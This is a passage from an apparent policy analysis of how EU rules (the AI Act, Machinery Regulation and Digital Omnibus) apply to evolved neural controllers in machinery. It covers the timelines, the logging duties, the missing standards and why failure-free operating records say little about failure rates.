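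Under the new definition, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to the explanatory text, systems meant only for automation or performance optimisation do not fulfil a safety function. Manufacturers and regulators could reasonably disagree about an evolved controller whose purpose is to move a robot arm quickly. Its purpose would seem to exclude it, but it appears to qualify under the second part of the definition because the arm can crush a hand if the controller fails.

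| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | New definition of a safety component |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment, and the deadline for equivalent rules on machinery |

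Machinery is listed separately because the European Union no longer applies these duties to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that this spares manufacturers a second assessment, and that the effect on safety depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that workers' protection remains uncertain until then. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this objection by requiring self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions and keep them for a year. But the data are only for proving compliance when a national authority asks, so the driver would still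 have no right to see them.

The technical standards that manufacturers are to follow are also late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one had been published, and it covers quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no official European standard for how much testing a learned controller needs.

None of these European rules appears to treat evolution differently from other training. The closest thing to a distinction is a list of codes in the Digital Omnibus for the kinds of AI an assessment body is qualified to examine. One code covers "search and optimisation", and another covers systems that "learn from their environment". An evolved network could go under either, since a search algorithm produced it and it acquired its behaviour through trials. The choice matters because an expert in search algorithms may know little about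 testing neural networks.

### What records of use cannot show

Even a perfect record supports only a modest claim. If a controller runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, and its failure rate is constant, the upper limit on that rate at 99% confidence is

4.6 / T

Four years of uninterrupted running at the ENEOS plant would be about 35,000 hours, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 7,600 hours. This is 13 times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 1. It also applies to the controller together with its rules, alarms and operators, any of which may have prevented a failure that the controller alone would have caused.

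The calculation assumes that every failure becomes known. If each one has only a probability r of reaching the public, a record without reported failures gives the weaker limit

4.6 / (rT)

If only one failure in ten is reported, the ENEOS figure rises to one failure in 760 hours. For evolved controllers, r and T are unknown and probably small, so the absence of reported accidents sets no useful limit on their failure rate.

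Official accident data will not soon show how safe evolved controllers are in service. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU member states supply accident figures every five years, mostly by type of machine, such as saws and presses. An injury caused by a press with an evolved controller would probably be counted only as a press accident. The Commission has until August 2028 to extend a set of AI duties to machinery, including monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents. Even then, a report would identify the controller as evolved only if someone recorded how it was made.
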